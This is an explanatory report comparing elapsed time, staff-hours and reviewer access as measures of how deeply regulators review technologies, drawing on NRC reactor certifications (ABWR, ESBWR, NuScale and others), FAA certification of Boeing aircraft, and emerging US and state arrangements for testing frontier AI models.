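# Calendar time and reviewer effort as measures of how deeply a regulator has reviewed a technology

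## What review depth is, and what calendar time and staff-hours each measure

In a safety review, a public authority or another body outside the company examines a technology before people come to rely on it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews reactor designs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews aircraft designs, and each commonly takes years to review a new design. Outside assessors also examine the most capable AI models, usually before release and within weeks. Two reviews that take the same amount of time can differ severalfold in the work that goes into them, and a short review may involve more people than a long one. People still tend to compare reviews by duration because dates are easy to find.

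Reviews that take about the same calendar time can require different amounts of staff work, as two early reactor reviews show. The NRC certified General Electric's Advanced Boiling-Water Reactor and Combustion Engineering's System 80+ in the same month, May 1997. *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*, a 2016 NRC staff report, dates both applications to March 1989, although General Electric had been submitting its application in pieces since 1987. By those dates the reviews took about equally long, but the System 80+ took fewer staff resources because it was the second design of its kind to go through a new process. In a note under the report's table of durations, the NRC staff warn that the months may not reflect their level of effort. Some of that time was spent on policy questions, late answers from companies, or pauses that companies had requested.

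### Time, effort and depth

*Elapsed time* is the calendar time from the start of a review to its decision, including all waiting. *Active review time* is the part of elapsed time in which the reviewer is working on the case. The NRC staff proposed to publish two similar figures. One, the total duration, includes pauses that the company requests, and the other, the safety review duration, leaves them out. A review scheduled for 42 months that stopped for a year at the company's request would therefore count as 54 months on the first measure and 42 on the second. The safety review duration can still include idle time, because the agency's 2001 planning assumptions allowed a reviewer to work on another project while waiting for a company's answer.

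*Staff-hours* are the total hours the reviewer's staff work on a review. They exclude the company's own hours, including the time its engineers spend preparing answers.

*Review depth* is how much of the basis for a safety claim the reviewers checked, how independently they checked it, and how likely they were to find a serious fault. Depth is what matters to someone living near a reactor, and calendar time and staff-hours are only inputs to it. Agencies record these inputs but have no direct measure of depth, so anyone comparing reviews has to infer it.

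A simple identity connects people to hours:

staff-hours = average number of reviewers × hours each works

A hypothetical example shows how little calendar time indicates about staff-hours. In this example, each reviewer in a long review spends 1,000 hours a year on the case and the rest of the year on other work, while each reviewer in a short review works on the case full time, at 40 hours a week.

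| Invented review | Elapsed time | Average reviewers | Hours each | Staff-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and thin | 3 years | 4 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Long and well staffed | 3 years | 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Short and dense | 5 weeks | 60 | 200 | 12,000 |

The two three-year reviews differ fivefold in work. The five-week review contains exactly as much work as the thin one that lasted three years.

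The identity is only bookkeeping. It holds equally for 12,000 reviewers who work one hour each, though nobody thinks they could review a reactor. Whether the short, dense version is achievable depends on which tasks must wait for others, which the identity does not include.

### What both totals leave out

Suppose two reviews match in months and in hours. They could still differ greatly in depth, for reasons that neither total records.

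Expertise affects how much a reviewer can check in an hour, and someone who already knows the design can check more than a newcomer. When Westinghouse applied for certification of its AP1000 reactor, a larger version of its already certified AP600, the NRC assigned reviewers from the earlier project where it could, and they reused conclusions that still held. Staff-hours can also increase without adding much depth. AREVA, the company behind the U.S. EPR reactor, kept revising parts of its safety report that the NRC had already reviewed, so the staff had to review them again, and the repeated work counted toward the total hours.

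Staff-hour totals also exclude equipment. A *confirmatory analysis* is a calculation or test that the regulator performs itself to check the applicant's result, and it may need a test rig or computer code that takes years to build. The NRC did more independent confirmatory testing for the AP600 than for the two designs it had certified before. In AI, the equivalent resource is computing power. A set of tests that runs overnight on a thousand processors adds almost nothing to staff-hours.

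Review depth also depends on access to the system and its documents, which is closely tied to independence from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole organisation as well as the single model. The paper puts the best current practice at the first level and judges the top two not yet feasible. An auditor working at the first level could spend another thousand hours on the audit and still have to take the company's word on the same points.

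Finally, neither total measures whether the effort went to the dangerous parts. In another invented case, a safety claim rests on twenty analyses, one of which contains a serious fault. The reviewers have time to redo five of them and can only read the other fifteen. Redoing an analysis exposes a fault 80% of the time, and reading it exposes a fault 10% of the time. The chance of finding the fault can vary even when the staff-hours and calendar time stay the same. If the reviewers pick their five at random, the chance is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 28%. If they know the technology well enough to have a 60% chance of picking the faulty analysis as one of the five, the chance of finding the fault rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. If the company withholds the input data, the reviewers can't redo any analyses and the chance falls to 10%, assuming that a second reading adds nothing.

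### How the three kinds of review run

*Design certification* is the NRC's approval of a standard reactor design, separate from permission to build one. The *applicant*, the company seeking approval, usually starts with voluntary talks to settle policy questions early. It then files a safety analysis report detailed enough for the staff to reach a final conclusion on every safety question. The staff take about two months to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and they turn some away. The Korean APR1400 failed this step in 2013 and was resubmitted a year later. The safety review then proceeds in six phases. The staff draft a preliminary evaluation and send the applicant *requests for additional information* (RAIs), which are formal written questions. They then write an evaluation that marks the unresolved items, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel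 of experts separate from the staff, examines it. The staff resolve those items, the committee examines the result, and the staff issue their final evaluation. The Commission then writes the design into regulation, and the certification lasts 15 years. A *round* is one cycle of question or test, answer or repair, and renewed check, and a difficult issue can go through several.

*Type certification* is the approval of an aircraft design by an aviation authority such as the FAA. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of airworthiness rules the design must meet, with special conditions for features the rules do not cover. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance, by calculation, laboratory test, ground test or flight test, and does most of this work itself. FAA engineers make some of the compliance findings, which are decisions that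 the evidence is good enough. Under *delegation*, the manufacturer's own authorised staff make the others on the FAA's behalf. Before the official flight tests begin, the FAA reviews the manufacturer's own results to decide whether the aircraft is ready. It issues the type certificate once the required findings are complete. Delegation makes staff-hours hard to interpret, because a count of FAA hours alone misses much of the checking, while adding the delegates' hours includes people whose salaries the manufacturer pays.

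A *frontier AI review* is an assessment of a highly capable AI model by people outside the developing team, usually before release. The steps aren't standardised, but typically the developer lets a government institute or a private testing organisation use a nearly finished model. The testers measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, try to get around the model's safeguards, and report what they find. The developer decides what to repair and when to release. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products. Developers that give assessors more access do so through individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

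The American government has added its own review route. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to determine which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No one has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place.

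The order limits a review's elapsed time to 30 days but sets no number of reviewers or amount of computing power, so a review could involve almost any amount of work. Budgets give a rough idea of how much capacity varies. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report in Spanish from November 2026, reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The two centres could hardly do the same amount of work on the same model in a month.

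### No licensing review to compare with

The United States has no general licensing review of frontier AI to compare with a licensing review of a reactor. Section 3 of the executive order bars reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Some observers think something like a licence exists anyway. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that while officials were still writing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week gated rollout. These episodes suggest that the government can hold a model back. But a comparison with the NRC requires a review with published criteria and a reasoned decision at the end, not just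 the power to delay a release.

Congress may yet require review before release. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026 would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before releasing them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and a developer could proceed if the government missed its deadline. This too would limit calendar time without guaranteeing any amount of reviewer effort. Later that month, Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the federal proposals for mandatory evaluation had not yet become law. On December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form action by the incoming Congress would take.

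State laws go further on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model before deploying it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's similar duties begin in January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state-backed centre will evaluate advanced systems independently. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These audits provide an outside check on the company rather than on each model, examining whether it substantially complies with the act and how good its internal controls are. None of these accounts describes a requirement that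 developers wait for a state official to approve a model.

So the comparison has to be between reviews that end in a legal approval and assessments that mostly end in advice. It can still be informative about depth, because the power to refuse approval doesn't make a fault easier to find. Legal power matters more for access, and for whether anyone repairs the fault afterwards.

### Three possible answers

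Could a frontier AI review of a few weeks go as deep as a reactor or aircraft review of several years?

One view is that effort can replace time, and that long reviews are long mainly because agencies are short of people and applicants are slow to reply. Some evidence from the NRC supports this view. Its review of Mitsubishi's US-APWR reactor started slowly because the agency had not budgeted for it and had many other applications in the queue. If the view is right, assigning sixty people instead of four should remove most of the delay, and well-staffed short reviews should find about as many serious faults as long ones.

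A second answer is that dependent steps impose a *minimum duration*, the time a review needs however many people or computers are added. Nobody can repair a fault before someone has found it, or test the repair before it exists. The longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before is the *critical path*, and its length is the minimum duration. If this answer is right, extra reviewers help only up to a point, and we would learn more from the number of rounds and how long each one takes than from total hours.

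The third answer is that calendar time and staff-hours are both poor guides to depth, because what reviewers can see and what they examine matter more. If so, we should expect to find serious faults that survived years of review and very large numbers of staff-hours, and small teams that found such faults quickly once they had the right documents. Evidence that depth rises steadily with hours, regardless of what reviewers can see, would count against this answer.

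The last two answers can both be true. A review might need at least six weeks for repairs and retests, and still be shallow after six months because the reviewers never saw how the developer trained the model. A longer review is also not always safer in AI, because an AI system keeps changing during the review, while a reactor design can stay fairly stable. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

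## Reactor reviews: the record of months, hours and questions

The NRC charges reactor applicants by the hour for its reviewers' work, so its records include the hours spent as well as the dates. These records are a good place to check whether adding reviewers shortens a review.

### Staff-hours for six certifications

*New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (NRC, 2025) summarises the agency's work on six completed design certifications. The reviews took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff-hours, with an average of 179,395. At 2,000 working hours a year, the average is about 90 years of one person's work.

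The hours cover engineering review and project management by the NRC's professional staff, including the safety evaluation and the environmental documents. They exclude all contact with the company before it applied, and all work by contractors. The agency has no figures for contractors' work on design certifications, but the omission may matter, judging by combined licences, which let a company build and operate a reactor at a particular site. On those, NRC staff spent an average of 89,261 hours, and the agency paid contractors an average of $5.02 million. At the agency's rate of $317 an hour, the contractors added about 18% to the staff charges.

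The NRC does not name the six designs in the table, which is a more serious gap for comparing months with hours. Readers cannot tell from the table whether the review that took 257,104 hours also took many months. The figures also match those in the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023), so they include no review completed after January 2023.

### Months and money, design by design

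The published durations and costs do identify the reactor designs. In the table below, the months come from the NRC staff's 2016 report on design certifications. The other columns come from *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association. NEI took the costs from figures that the NRC's chairman sent to Senator James Inhofe in 2015 and adjusted them for inflation.

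| Design | Safety review (months) | Rulemaking (months) | Submission to certification (years) | Cost (millions of 2017 dollars) | RAIs | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 61 | 34 | 9.6 | 32.1 | 2,317 | 5 |
| System 80+ | 39 | 33 | 8.2 | 24.1 | 532 | 10 |
| AP600 | 69 | 15 | 7.5 | 41.0 | 5,005 | 15 |
| AP1000 and its amendment | 27 and 43 | 19 and 17 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 7,022 | 34 |
| ESBWR | 63 | 43 | 9.1 | 78.4 | 7,345 | 33 |

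The ABWR is General Electric's Advanced Boiling-Water Reactor, and the ESBWR is a later GE-Hitachi design that cools its core by natural circulation. In an audit, NRC staff examine company documents that are not part of the formal application. The safety review and the rulemaking can overlap, so adding their months together may count the same time twice. The NRC staff's warning that durations may not reflect their effort applies to every row.

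The safety reviews of the ABWR and the ESBWR took almost the same number of months, 61 and 63, but the ESBWR cost 2.4 times as much to review. The AP600 had the longest safety review of all, yet it cost about half as much to review as the ESBWR.

Across the five designs, the correlation between years and cost is about 0.2, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. If x is each design's distance from the average number of years, and y its distance from the average cost, then

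r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²) = 14.7 / √(2.65 × 1,836) ≈ 0.21

This correlation is fragile. It rests on only five points, and dropping the ESBWR alone changes it to −0.20. The choice of starting date matters even more. NEI counts the ABWR's review time from the first piece of the application, in September 1987, while the NRC staff count it from March 1989. Using the later date cuts the ABWR's time from 9.6 years to 8.2 and raises the correlation to 0.70.

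NEI's costs also include fees for discussions before the application, while its years begin at submission. The AP1000 row combines the original certification of 2002 to 2006 with an amendment that ran from 2007 to 2011, and leaves out the 16 months between them. Dollars are an imperfect substitute for hours, because the NRC's hourly rate includes overheads and changes over time. So the five designs are not enough to establish whether longer reviews generally involve more work.

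The number of questions follows cost much more closely, with a correlation of 0.91 across the same five designs, and has almost no correlation with years (−0.03). A link with cost makes sense because staff must write each question, read the answer and decide whether it resolves the issue. The same caution about having only five data points applies.

Dividing cost by years gives a rough measure of how intensively the NRC worked on each review. The ABWR and System 80+ reviews each cost about $3 million a year, the AP600 and AP1000 reviews between $5 million and $7 million, and the ESBWR review almost $9 million. Two reviews that never reached certification, of the U.S. EPR and the US-APWR, each cost about $13 million a year up to early 2015. NuScale Power, whose small reactor the NRC began reviewing in 2017, estimated its bill for the first 14 months at $28 million, or $24 million a year. That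 was about eight times the annual cost of the System 80+ review, yet NuScale's safety review was scheduled to take slightly longer, at 42 months compared with 39. The comparison is loose, because NuScale's design was more novel and its figure covers the busiest part of the review.

### What the extra hours bought

NEI thinks much of the added effort was wasted. Its *Examples of NRC Performance* argues that review durations, hours and costs all rose significantly while the NRC put time into activities with "a negligible effect on safety". NEI's 2018 report describes cases where reviewers asked for more detail than a safety finding needed, reopened matters the NRC had already approved, or applied requirements that duplicated others. NEI also pointed out that NuScale's design had only a third as many safety systems as a large reactor, and argued that reviewing it should therefore have cost much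 less.

NEI has an interest in the answer because its members pay the fees, and its report lists a NuScale executive as a significant contributor. NEI also slightly overstates the trend. It reports that costs more than quadrupled, but in its own inflation-adjusted table the most expensive review cost 3.9 times as much as the cheapest. The increase is still real, and the underlying figures come from the NRC.

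The bigger weakness in NEI's case is that cost and question counts do not measure what reviewers found. Showing that the extra hours did little to improve safety would require a record of which questions led to a design change and which led only to more text. NEI's examples show that some questions led only to more text, but not how common these were.

The NRC staff answered a later version of the complaint in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), which looks back at the NuScale review. In a June 2021 letter, NEI had asked for reviews that take under two years and cost under $10 million. At $317 an hour, $10 million buys about 31,500 hours, less than a third of the fewest hours on record for a design certification. The staff replied that they already published generic schedules, and that cost depends on the design's complexity and novelty, the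 quality of the application, and how much the company discusses with them before applying.

They also conceded part of the criticism. The staff had not routinely set or managed estimates of effort in earlier reviews. During the NuScale review, individual reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole design, and some areas may have received more effort than their risk justified. Even the agency's own account therefore makes it hard to treat total hours as a measure of depth.

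### Where the months went

Late and inadequate answers from AREVA slowed the U.S. EPR review. The company needed more than the 30 days the NRC allowed to answer difficult questions, and its revisions to the safety report repeatedly led to new questions. The NRC staff issued six revised schedules over five years. They also tried to reduce the number of rounds of questions by reading AREVA's draft answers before it submitted final ones. The staff spent more effort and saw no gain in resolving the technical issues, so they dropped the practice.

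The hardest problem was the digital instrumentation and control system, the computers that monitor the reactor and trigger its safety equipment. In July 2013 the staff told AREVA that it had not shown the system to be independent and diverse enough, largely because the design was too complex. Regulators in Finland, France, China and other countries, who were sharing their work on the same reactor, consistently raised similar concerns. Their common position dates from March 2011, so several agencies had identified the problem by then. The remaining delay came mostly from AREVA's difficulty in resolving it, and more NRC reviewers could not have redesigned the system. AREVA asked the NRC to suspend the review in February 2015, when it had already cost more than any completed certification in NEI's table.

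Mitsubishi's US-APWR review lost time for different reasons. It started with too few NRC reviewers, and the company changed its methods. Mitsubishi modified the computer code behind its accident analysis, so the staff had to review the code before they could review the analysis. The company also changed how it calculated the effects of earthquakes, and the resulting work altered the plant's layout. Mitsubishi submitted 116 of its 163 technical reports after the first year of the review.

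In November 2013 Mitsubishi asked to slow the review so that its engineers could help restart Japanese reactors after the Fukushima accident. The NRC then worked on one or two chapters at a time. NEI's table of questions lists the review as 9.9 years old in November 2017, but the NRC did far less reviewing in the last four of those years than in the earlier ones.

In October 2006 a newly created NRC office took over the ESBWR review, and the change of reviewers also added to both the reviewer hours and the length of the review. The staff then sent GE-Hitachi a large number of questions over a short period. The company struggled to process them, and the staff struggled to process the answers. Any plan to shorten a review by adding people faces this difficulty, because many reviewers working at once can produce questions faster than the applicant can answer them.

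Rulemaking adds a stage that has little to do with technical depth. The proposed rule, public comment and final rule took 34 months for the ABWR and 15 for the AP600. The staff's target in 2016 was 13 months, including some overlap with the safety review. The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), the rule that certified the design, appeared in the Federal Register about 29 months after the staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020.

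### Knowledge that arrived during the review

During some of the delay, reviewers obtained information they could not have had at the start. In late 2011 the NRC told GE-Hitachi that it needed more information about the ESBWR's steam dryer, which removes moisture from steam before it reaches the turbine. The concern came from operating plants that had raised their power output above the original level. By the staff's count, the 63-month safety review had ended around March 2011, so part of the 43 months recorded as rulemaking was spent on a safety issue. The NRC issued the final rule in autumn 2014.

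The ESBWR review is evidence against using either calendar time or staff-hours to measure depth. After more than five years of review and over 7,000 questions, the staff still lacked information they needed for their safety findings, and they learned this from experience with other reactors.

While the NRC was reviewing Westinghouse's amendment to the certified AP1000 design, builders were already constructing AP1000s at two sites in China. That construction revealed the need for further design changes. Westinghouse submitted these to the NRC, and they affected the schedule. Construction of AREVA's reactors in Finland, France and China likewise provided information for the U.S. EPR review and led to changes to parts that the NRC had already finished reviewing.

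In all three cases the extra months were useful because someone was operating or building a plant in the meantime. The staff recorded no comparable benefit from Mitsubishi's slowdown. Reviewers learn more from a longer review only if they have a source of new information, and adding reviewers does not make a plant run for longer or speed up construction.

By contrast, the safety review for the AP1000's original certification took 27 months, the shortest in the table, partly because the staff could reuse work from the AP600. Before the review, the NRC had forecast that it would need significantly fewer resources than the AP600 review. The shorter review probably meant less new work, because earlier reviewers had already done part of it.

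### The NuScale review

The NRC had never reviewed a reactor like NuScale's US600 design, which consists of twelve small reactor modules in a pool of water. Gravity and natural circulation cool the reactor cores, so the design does not depend on pumps or a safety-grade electricity supply.

NuScale began talking to the NRC in 2008 and paid about $12 million in fees before it applied at the end of 2016. Neither the 42-month schedule nor the NRC's published totals for design certifications would include these discussions, although they settled some issues early. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017. According to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, the staff finished their preliminary evaluation and first questions in April 2018. They completed an evaluation with open items in July 2019 and one without open items that December, then issued the final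 evaluation on August 28, 2020, eleven days before the deadline.

NuScale had applied with parts of the design unfinished. The NRC staff's 2022 account lists important tests, analyses and engineering evaluations that the company had not completed or, in some cases, begun. The company did the required piping calculations while the staff were reviewing the application. The staff and the company tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", some of which arose because the design was incomplete or the supporting evidence was not yet available.

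The emergency cooling valves were one of them. They included an inadvertent actuation block valve, meant to stop an emergency valve from opening at the wrong moment. NuScale had not included the block valve in the design it described at the first pre-application meetings, and the test results the staff needed were not ready when it applied. The tests took place during the review and led to many design changes and further analysis. The NRC could not have assessed the results before the tests were done, however many reviewers it had. A dispute over whether the design had to allow for the failure of the block valve went up to the agency's senior leadership.

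Boron redistribution was another late problem. Boron dissolved in a reactor's cooling water helps control the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into water with very little boron. If enough of this diluted water flowed back into the core after the emergency cooling system had operated, the chain reaction could restart in a reactor that had already shut down. The NRC staff list this among the notable issues that led to design changes during the review.

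The staff's list does not show who raised the boron problem or when. The NRC records on its schedule page that a NuScale design change in spring 2020 delayed the advisory committee's last phase from June 23 to July 31, but does not identify the change. The boron problem may have been the cause, and the timing would fit a serious issue that emerged three years into the review. Neither record shows whether the NRC staff, the advisory committee or NuScale's own engineers noticed it first. This matters because a fault the company finds while finishing its design is weaker evidence of a deep review than one the reviewers find themselves.

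The other changes, also substantial, concerned how the containment responds to certain accidents, possible unstable flow in the steam generators, possible leakage through a gas monitoring system, and the settings at which the reactor shuts itself down. The last change required NuScale to reanalyse several accidents. The staff spent many additional hours on new information and confirmatory analyses. Even if NEI's complaints about unnecessary questions have merit, at least part of the effort in this review went into faults and gaps that affected the design.

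The time NuScale took to answer questions limited how fast each round could go. The NRC proposed 30 days for each answer, and NuScale asked for 60 so that it could give better answers. It met the 60-day target about 70% of the time for questions on the application itself. Many of the late answers concerned the highly challenging issues. At 60 days each, three successive answers take about six months, not counting the staff's time to read them. Applicants also complained about waiting, and NEI reported that they often waited months to hear whether an answer was good enough.

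The NRC met its schedule partly by letting some work run past a milestone. It treated the second phase as complete in July 2019 even though the evaluations of two chapters, one of them on accident analysis, were still preliminary. The staff resolved the remaining issues before the end of the fourth phase. Deferring them kept the rest of the review moving, but it also means that milestone dates do not reliably show when the work was finished.

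These public accounts do not give the total staff-hours for NuScale's review, but NuScale put the first phase at 115,000 hours in a release carried by Business Wire and repeated by Modern Power Systems. That is more than the lowest total for a complete certification in the NRC's table, 108,000 hours. The phase lasted about 13 months from acceptance, which implies the equivalent of about 53 people working full time.

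NuScale's bills allow a rough estimate of the total hours. By the end of February 2018 the company had paid about $28 million and was paying about $2 million a month, so it would have paid about $31 million by the end of the first phase in mid-April. Dividing that by the company's count of 115,000 hours gives $270 an hour, close to the NRC's rate of $290 a few years later, which suggests that the company was counting the hours the NRC billed. NuScale expected the whole certification to cost between $55 million and $65 million, or 204,000 to 241,000 hours at $270 an hour. This estimate relies on a 2018 forecast, and the staff later acknowledged that they exceeded their internal estimates. If it is about right, NuScale's review took more hours than the average certification but fewer months than the reviews of the ABWR, AP600 or ESBWR.

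NuScale reported spending more than two million hours and over $500 million on preparing the application, and it made more than two million pages of supporting information available for NRC audits. The reviewers were checking work that had taken roughly ten times their own effort, so they had to choose what to examine closely.

NuScale also received fewer formal questions than many earlier applicants, and presented this as evidence of a thorough application. The NRC had asked 1,111 by mid-November 2017. But the agency had started to rely more on audits, in which staff can read the company's documents and talk to its engineers before deciding whether to ask a written question. NEI noted that the fall in questions had not reduced the cost of the review. Question counts may have tracked reviewers' effort fairly well for the older designs, but they are less useful once reviewers can get the same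 information in other ways.

### Shorter reviews since 2023

NuScale later applied for approval of a more powerful version, the US460. NRC (2025) announced that it had accepted the application in July 2023 and issued the final safety evaluation on May 28, 2025, "ahead of schedule and under budget". The review took about 22 months from acceptance to final evaluation, compared with 41 for the US600.

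The agency did not give staff-hours in that announcement. "Under budget" means that the review used fewer resources than planned, but not necessarily fewer than the earlier review. Hours probably fell, because the US460 is based in part on the US600 and the staff did not have to start again. They also matched their effort to risk, Power Magazine reported. The company sought a standard design approval, which needs no rulemaking and is less legally final than a certification, so regulators can reopen settled issues later. The review may have taken fewer months and hours because the NRC had less new material to review and a different kind of decision to make.

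The NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review* divides chapters into those needing low, medium and high effort, and allows 8, 12 and 16 months for them respectively. The staff planned to finish the first phase in November 2024, 16 months after accepting the application. Because the high-effort chapters set that date, finishing the easier ones sooner would not have brought it forward. Management approval, the advisory committee's review and the final report took up the last eight months of the plan, a third of the total.

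Later schedules save time mainly in this final stretch. TerraPower applied for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Finan (2025) recounts in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* that the NRC first planned a 27-month review and then cut it to 19 months. It arranged for managers, environmental reviewers and the advisory committee to work in parallel while staff finished the safety evaluation. This shortened the last stage from nine months to four, which accounts for five of the eight months saved.

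Finan, who wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, considers the parallel approach just as effective. She gives no staff-hours and doesn't compare the faults that reviewers found under the two approaches. The way the NRC saved time suggests that it did much the same work in a shorter period, but this is an inference from the schedule. Finan wrote in October 2025, when the review was on schedule and the NRC had not yet decided on the permit. Her comparison with the 46 months of the first AP1000 certification is loose, as she acknowledges, because a construction permit is a different kind of approval.

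The review of a Tennessee Valley Authority project at Clinch River has an even shorter target of just under 17 months. Its reviewers can draw on a site permit the NRC had already issued and on work by Canada's nuclear regulator. The NRC has spent an average of about 29,000 staff-hours on a site permit, so some of the months saved reflect work done before the review began. In its 2021 letter, NEI itself warned the NRC against using the pre-application period as a hidden extension of the review.

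On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. According to Utility Dive, one of them would require the NRC to review new reactor applications within 18 months. Finan says a presidential order prompted the shorter Kemmerer schedule. The NRC could meet such a deadline by doing less work, by moving work earlier, or by assigning more people at once.

Staff numbers alone would not rule out the third option. Fitting the 179,395 hours of an average certification into 18 months would take about 10,000 hours a month, or 60 people working full time. The NRC already spent almost 9,000 hours a month on the first phase of the NuScale review. But the agency could not have supplied a finished valve test or a corrected design, and in the NuScale review those were still arriving in the third year.

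## Aircraft certification: hours, test flights and who did the checking

The NRC's staff-hour count for a reactor review measures its own reviewers' work. Aircraft regulators delegate some of the checking to the manufacturer, so a large total of hours for an aircraft could mean a lot of outside checking or a lot of work by the manufacturer.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. Two MAX 8s crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

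### Whose hours they were

Aviation Today (2019) reported that the certification took five years and more than 110,000 hours of engineering and test-pilot work, a description that could include Boeing's staff as well as the FAA's. The figure came from Carl Burleson, the FAA's acting deputy administrator. In written testimony of July 31, 2019, printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), he attributed the hours to "FAA safety engineers and test pilots". On that wording, the total excludes all of Boeing's work, including that of Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

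Burleson also stated that FAA staff "flew or supported" 297 test flights. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, had told senators that March that the FAA participated in 133 of the 297 flights, or 45%, according to Aviation Today. Both statements can be true if "supported" includes work such as approving a test plan or reading the results afterwards.

The review's starting date is uncertain. In *The State of Airline Safety*, Elwell (2019) dated Boeing's application to January 2012. Two months later, in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, Elwell (2019) dated the formal application to June 2012. The review took 62 months counting from the first date and 57 months counting from the second.

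The FAA has also published its hours for the Boeing 787, a larger and much more novel aircraft with a mostly composite structure. In an August 2011 announcement, reprinted by AviationPros as *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* (2011), the agency reported that its technical experts had logged more than 200,000 hours. Boeing had applied in March 2003, so the review took about 8.4 years.

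At 2,000 working hours a year, these totals equal an average of about 11 people working full time on the MAX and 12 on the 787. The FAA's effort per year was almost the same on both, so total hours rose roughly in proportion to the length of the review. Hours per year varied much more among the reactor reviews. But the aircraft comparison covers only two models from one manufacturer, and each review may have had busy and idle years that the averages don't show.

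The MAX total is close to the lowest the NRC has recorded for a reactor certification, and the 787 total is a little above the NRC's average. These similar totals don't imply a similar depth of review, because the FAA hours exclude the time Boeing's own staff spent making findings.

Flight-test figures need the same care, because the FAA has given two different totals for the 787. According to an FAA announcement, the six test aircraft had flown more than 4,645 hours by August 2011, and FAA crews had flown about a quarter of them, or roughly 1,160 hours. In *The Certification of the Boeing 787 Aircraft and the Lessons Learned*, Gilligan (2013), the FAA's associate administrator, told Congress that the process involved "over 900 hours of flight testing". She may have been counting only certification tests, while the announcement covered all flying by the test aircraft.

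### How delegation works

The FAA delegates certification work to companies under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It authorises each company as a whole, well before any particular aircraft comes up for certification. To qualify, a company needs experience with FAA certification, qualified staff, and an FAA-approved procedures manual that sets out what those staff may do on the agency's behalf. In 2019, 79 organisations held this authorisation, including Boeing.

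When a company proposes an aircraft, FAA staff read the design descriptions and project plans and decide where their involvement would most improve safety. They consider whether a feature is new, whether adequate standards exist for it, and how much they trust the company and its authorised staff. They then divide the work into items the FAA will approve and items the company's authorised staff will approve. The FAA always makes some decisions itself, such as whether an alternative to a rule is equally safe and what special conditions to write for novel features.

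Boeing's engineers do the tests and analyses for both groups of items. The FAA can hand over items it first kept as the project proceeds.

The hours therefore come from three groups: the FAA, Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and Boeing's other engineers. The public figures cover only parts of this work.

| Work | Whose hours | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of the 787, 2003–2011 | FAA technical experts | More than 200,000 |
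| Certification of the 737 MAX 8, 2012–2017 | FAA safety engineers and test pilots | 110,000 |
| Changes to the MAX after the crashes, up to October 2019 | Boeing | More than 100,000 |
| Safety assessments for the later 737-10 | Boeing | Tens of thousands |

None of these figures isolates the work of Boeing's authorised staff. Elwell estimated that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all certification itself, which gives a rough idea of how much work is delegated across the industry. At 2,000 hours a year each, those employees would work 20 million hours a year, while the FAA spent about 22,000 hours a year on the MAX. Elwell was defending delegation when he gave this estimate, and it can't be used to calculate a figure for Boeing because it covers every company the FAA certifies.

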